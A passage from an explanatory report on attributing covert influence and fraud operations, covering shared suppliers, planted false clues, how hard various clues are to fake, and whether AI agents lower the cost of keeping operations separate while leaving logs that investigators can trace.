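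Checking the other accounts showed that ordinary users had not also quoted the post, but it doesn't rule out a shared supplier. A company that sells reposts to many customers could use the same new, empty accounts for two unrelated campaigns. None of the accounts that claimed a leak had posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not tell from its own records whether the same people directed both groups.

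Investigators can reduce this risk by asking whether a common supplier alone could explain each trait the operations share. Shared accounts and servers could come from a supplier or from a closer connection. It is much harder to explain through a supplier why operations share a manager, budget or set of instructions, or why one group sent texts to the other before publishing them.

### Planted clues

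An operator can also leave a clue that points to somebody else, but most of the deception in these cases was simpler. The Burke Institute claimed an Israeli address and Bogus Bylines invented journalists, but neither seems to have tried to blame another country. The Peruvian emails came closer to doing so, because the operators got schools to hold events that newspapers could present as Ukrainian extremism.

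When operators might plant false clues, even genuine ones are weaker evidence, because investigators can't tell them apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators find Russian-language comments in the code of 20% of Russian operators' sites and 0.5% of other operators' sites. Finding one is then 40 times as likely if the operator is Russian. If 5% of the other operators start planting such comments, about 5.5% of non-Russian operators' sites will have them, and the ratio will fall to less than 4.

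Some clues are harder to fake than others. Anyone can write a comment in Russian, put an invented name in a registration record or paste another site's tracking code into a page. It would take far more preparation to fake a recovery email address that somebody has used for years, like the one that led the FBI to Meliorator's developer, or to fake several years of wage payments or control of another organization's domain. An investigator should therefore not let many easily faked clues outweigh a contradictory one that is hard to fake.

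It also matters whether the operators expected anyone to see the clue. The Burke Institute's translation error would be easy to fake on a public page, but the institute's promoters were also asking ChatGPT to remove signs of Russian, in prompts they presumably thought were private. Those prompts make a real slip more likely than a planted one. A very cautious operator might assume that AI companies read suspicious prompts and write misleading ones, but keeping this up for months would be difficult and would risk getting the account banned before the operation achieved anything.

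### Whether AI agents make separation cheaper

The AI agent in ScamFerret looked up information about websites, but agents can also write code, run it and fix errors. Tedious work doesn't slow them down, so they might make separate servers, templates and accounts much easier to set up.

Suppose a worker earning $10 an hour needs 15 minutes to set up each of 300 sites on shared infrastructure, or three hours to set up each one separately. The labor would cost $750 for the shared setup and $9,000 for the separate one. If an agent can do the separate setup for $2 a site, the cost falls to $600, less than the worker's shared setup. But separate servers at $5 a month each would still cost $18,000 a year, against perhaps $600 for one large server. The operators would also need many customer accounts and ways to pay for them, and an agent could fill in the forms but could not by itself supply 300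 bank cards.

Making sites easier to keep separate may not make the group safer if the operators respond by running more of them. If agents reduced the chance of a revealing mistake from 1% to 0.1% per site, the chance of at least one such mistake across 300 sites would fall from 95% to about 26%, but it would return to 95% if the group ran 3,000 sites.

Agents may also make the same choices repeatedly. One publishing tool gave the eighteen Armenian-language sites their distinctive image file names, and an agent following one set of instructions could leave a similar pattern on thousands of sites. Operators could ask for variety, but they would have to know which details to vary, and an investigator could connect the sites through a single detail they missed.

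In March 2026 Recorded Future wrote that it had not yet widely observed AI at the infrastructure level, meaning the servers and domains behind malicious activity. It expected operators to increasingly use AI to avoid detection and recover from disruption. The finding covers 2025 and rests mostly on malware data. A server configured by an AI agent may look the same from outside as one configured by a person, so a company that scans servers could miss much of this use. Better evidence will probably come from AI companies' logs or the operators' own machines.

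The Chinese team's requests for code to automate its logins, reported in June 2026, show operators using AI to manage many accounts, although ordinary software could do this long before. In October, Bot Mutiny summarized reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used Claude agents and an AI hacking tool called ARTEX against South Korean banks. Researchers found the agents' session histories and memory files in folders the attacker had left open to the public.

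This hacking case shows a new kind of record that investigators can look for, although nothing in the summary indicates that the agents bought domains or kept servers separate. An agent's history may list the commands it ran, the machines it used and the instructions it received. If one agent had set up all 300 of the agency's sites, its files could contain a full list of them.

Dividing work among people works because few of them know the whole operation. An operator who gives every task to one agent puts that knowledge in one place, either in files on a server or, if the agent uses a commercial model, in an AI company's records. The operator could use a self-hosted model, or divide the work among several providers as the Chinese dating studio did. But someone would still have to keep track of which agent had done what, and might well use a chatbot to organize that list.

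AI agents could also shorten the trail to the sponsor. A construction firm that could run twelve fake newspapers with an agent would no longer need a marketing agency, so there would be no agency employee to talk to the police and no suspicious invoice. But the domain and server bills would then lead to someone at the firm.
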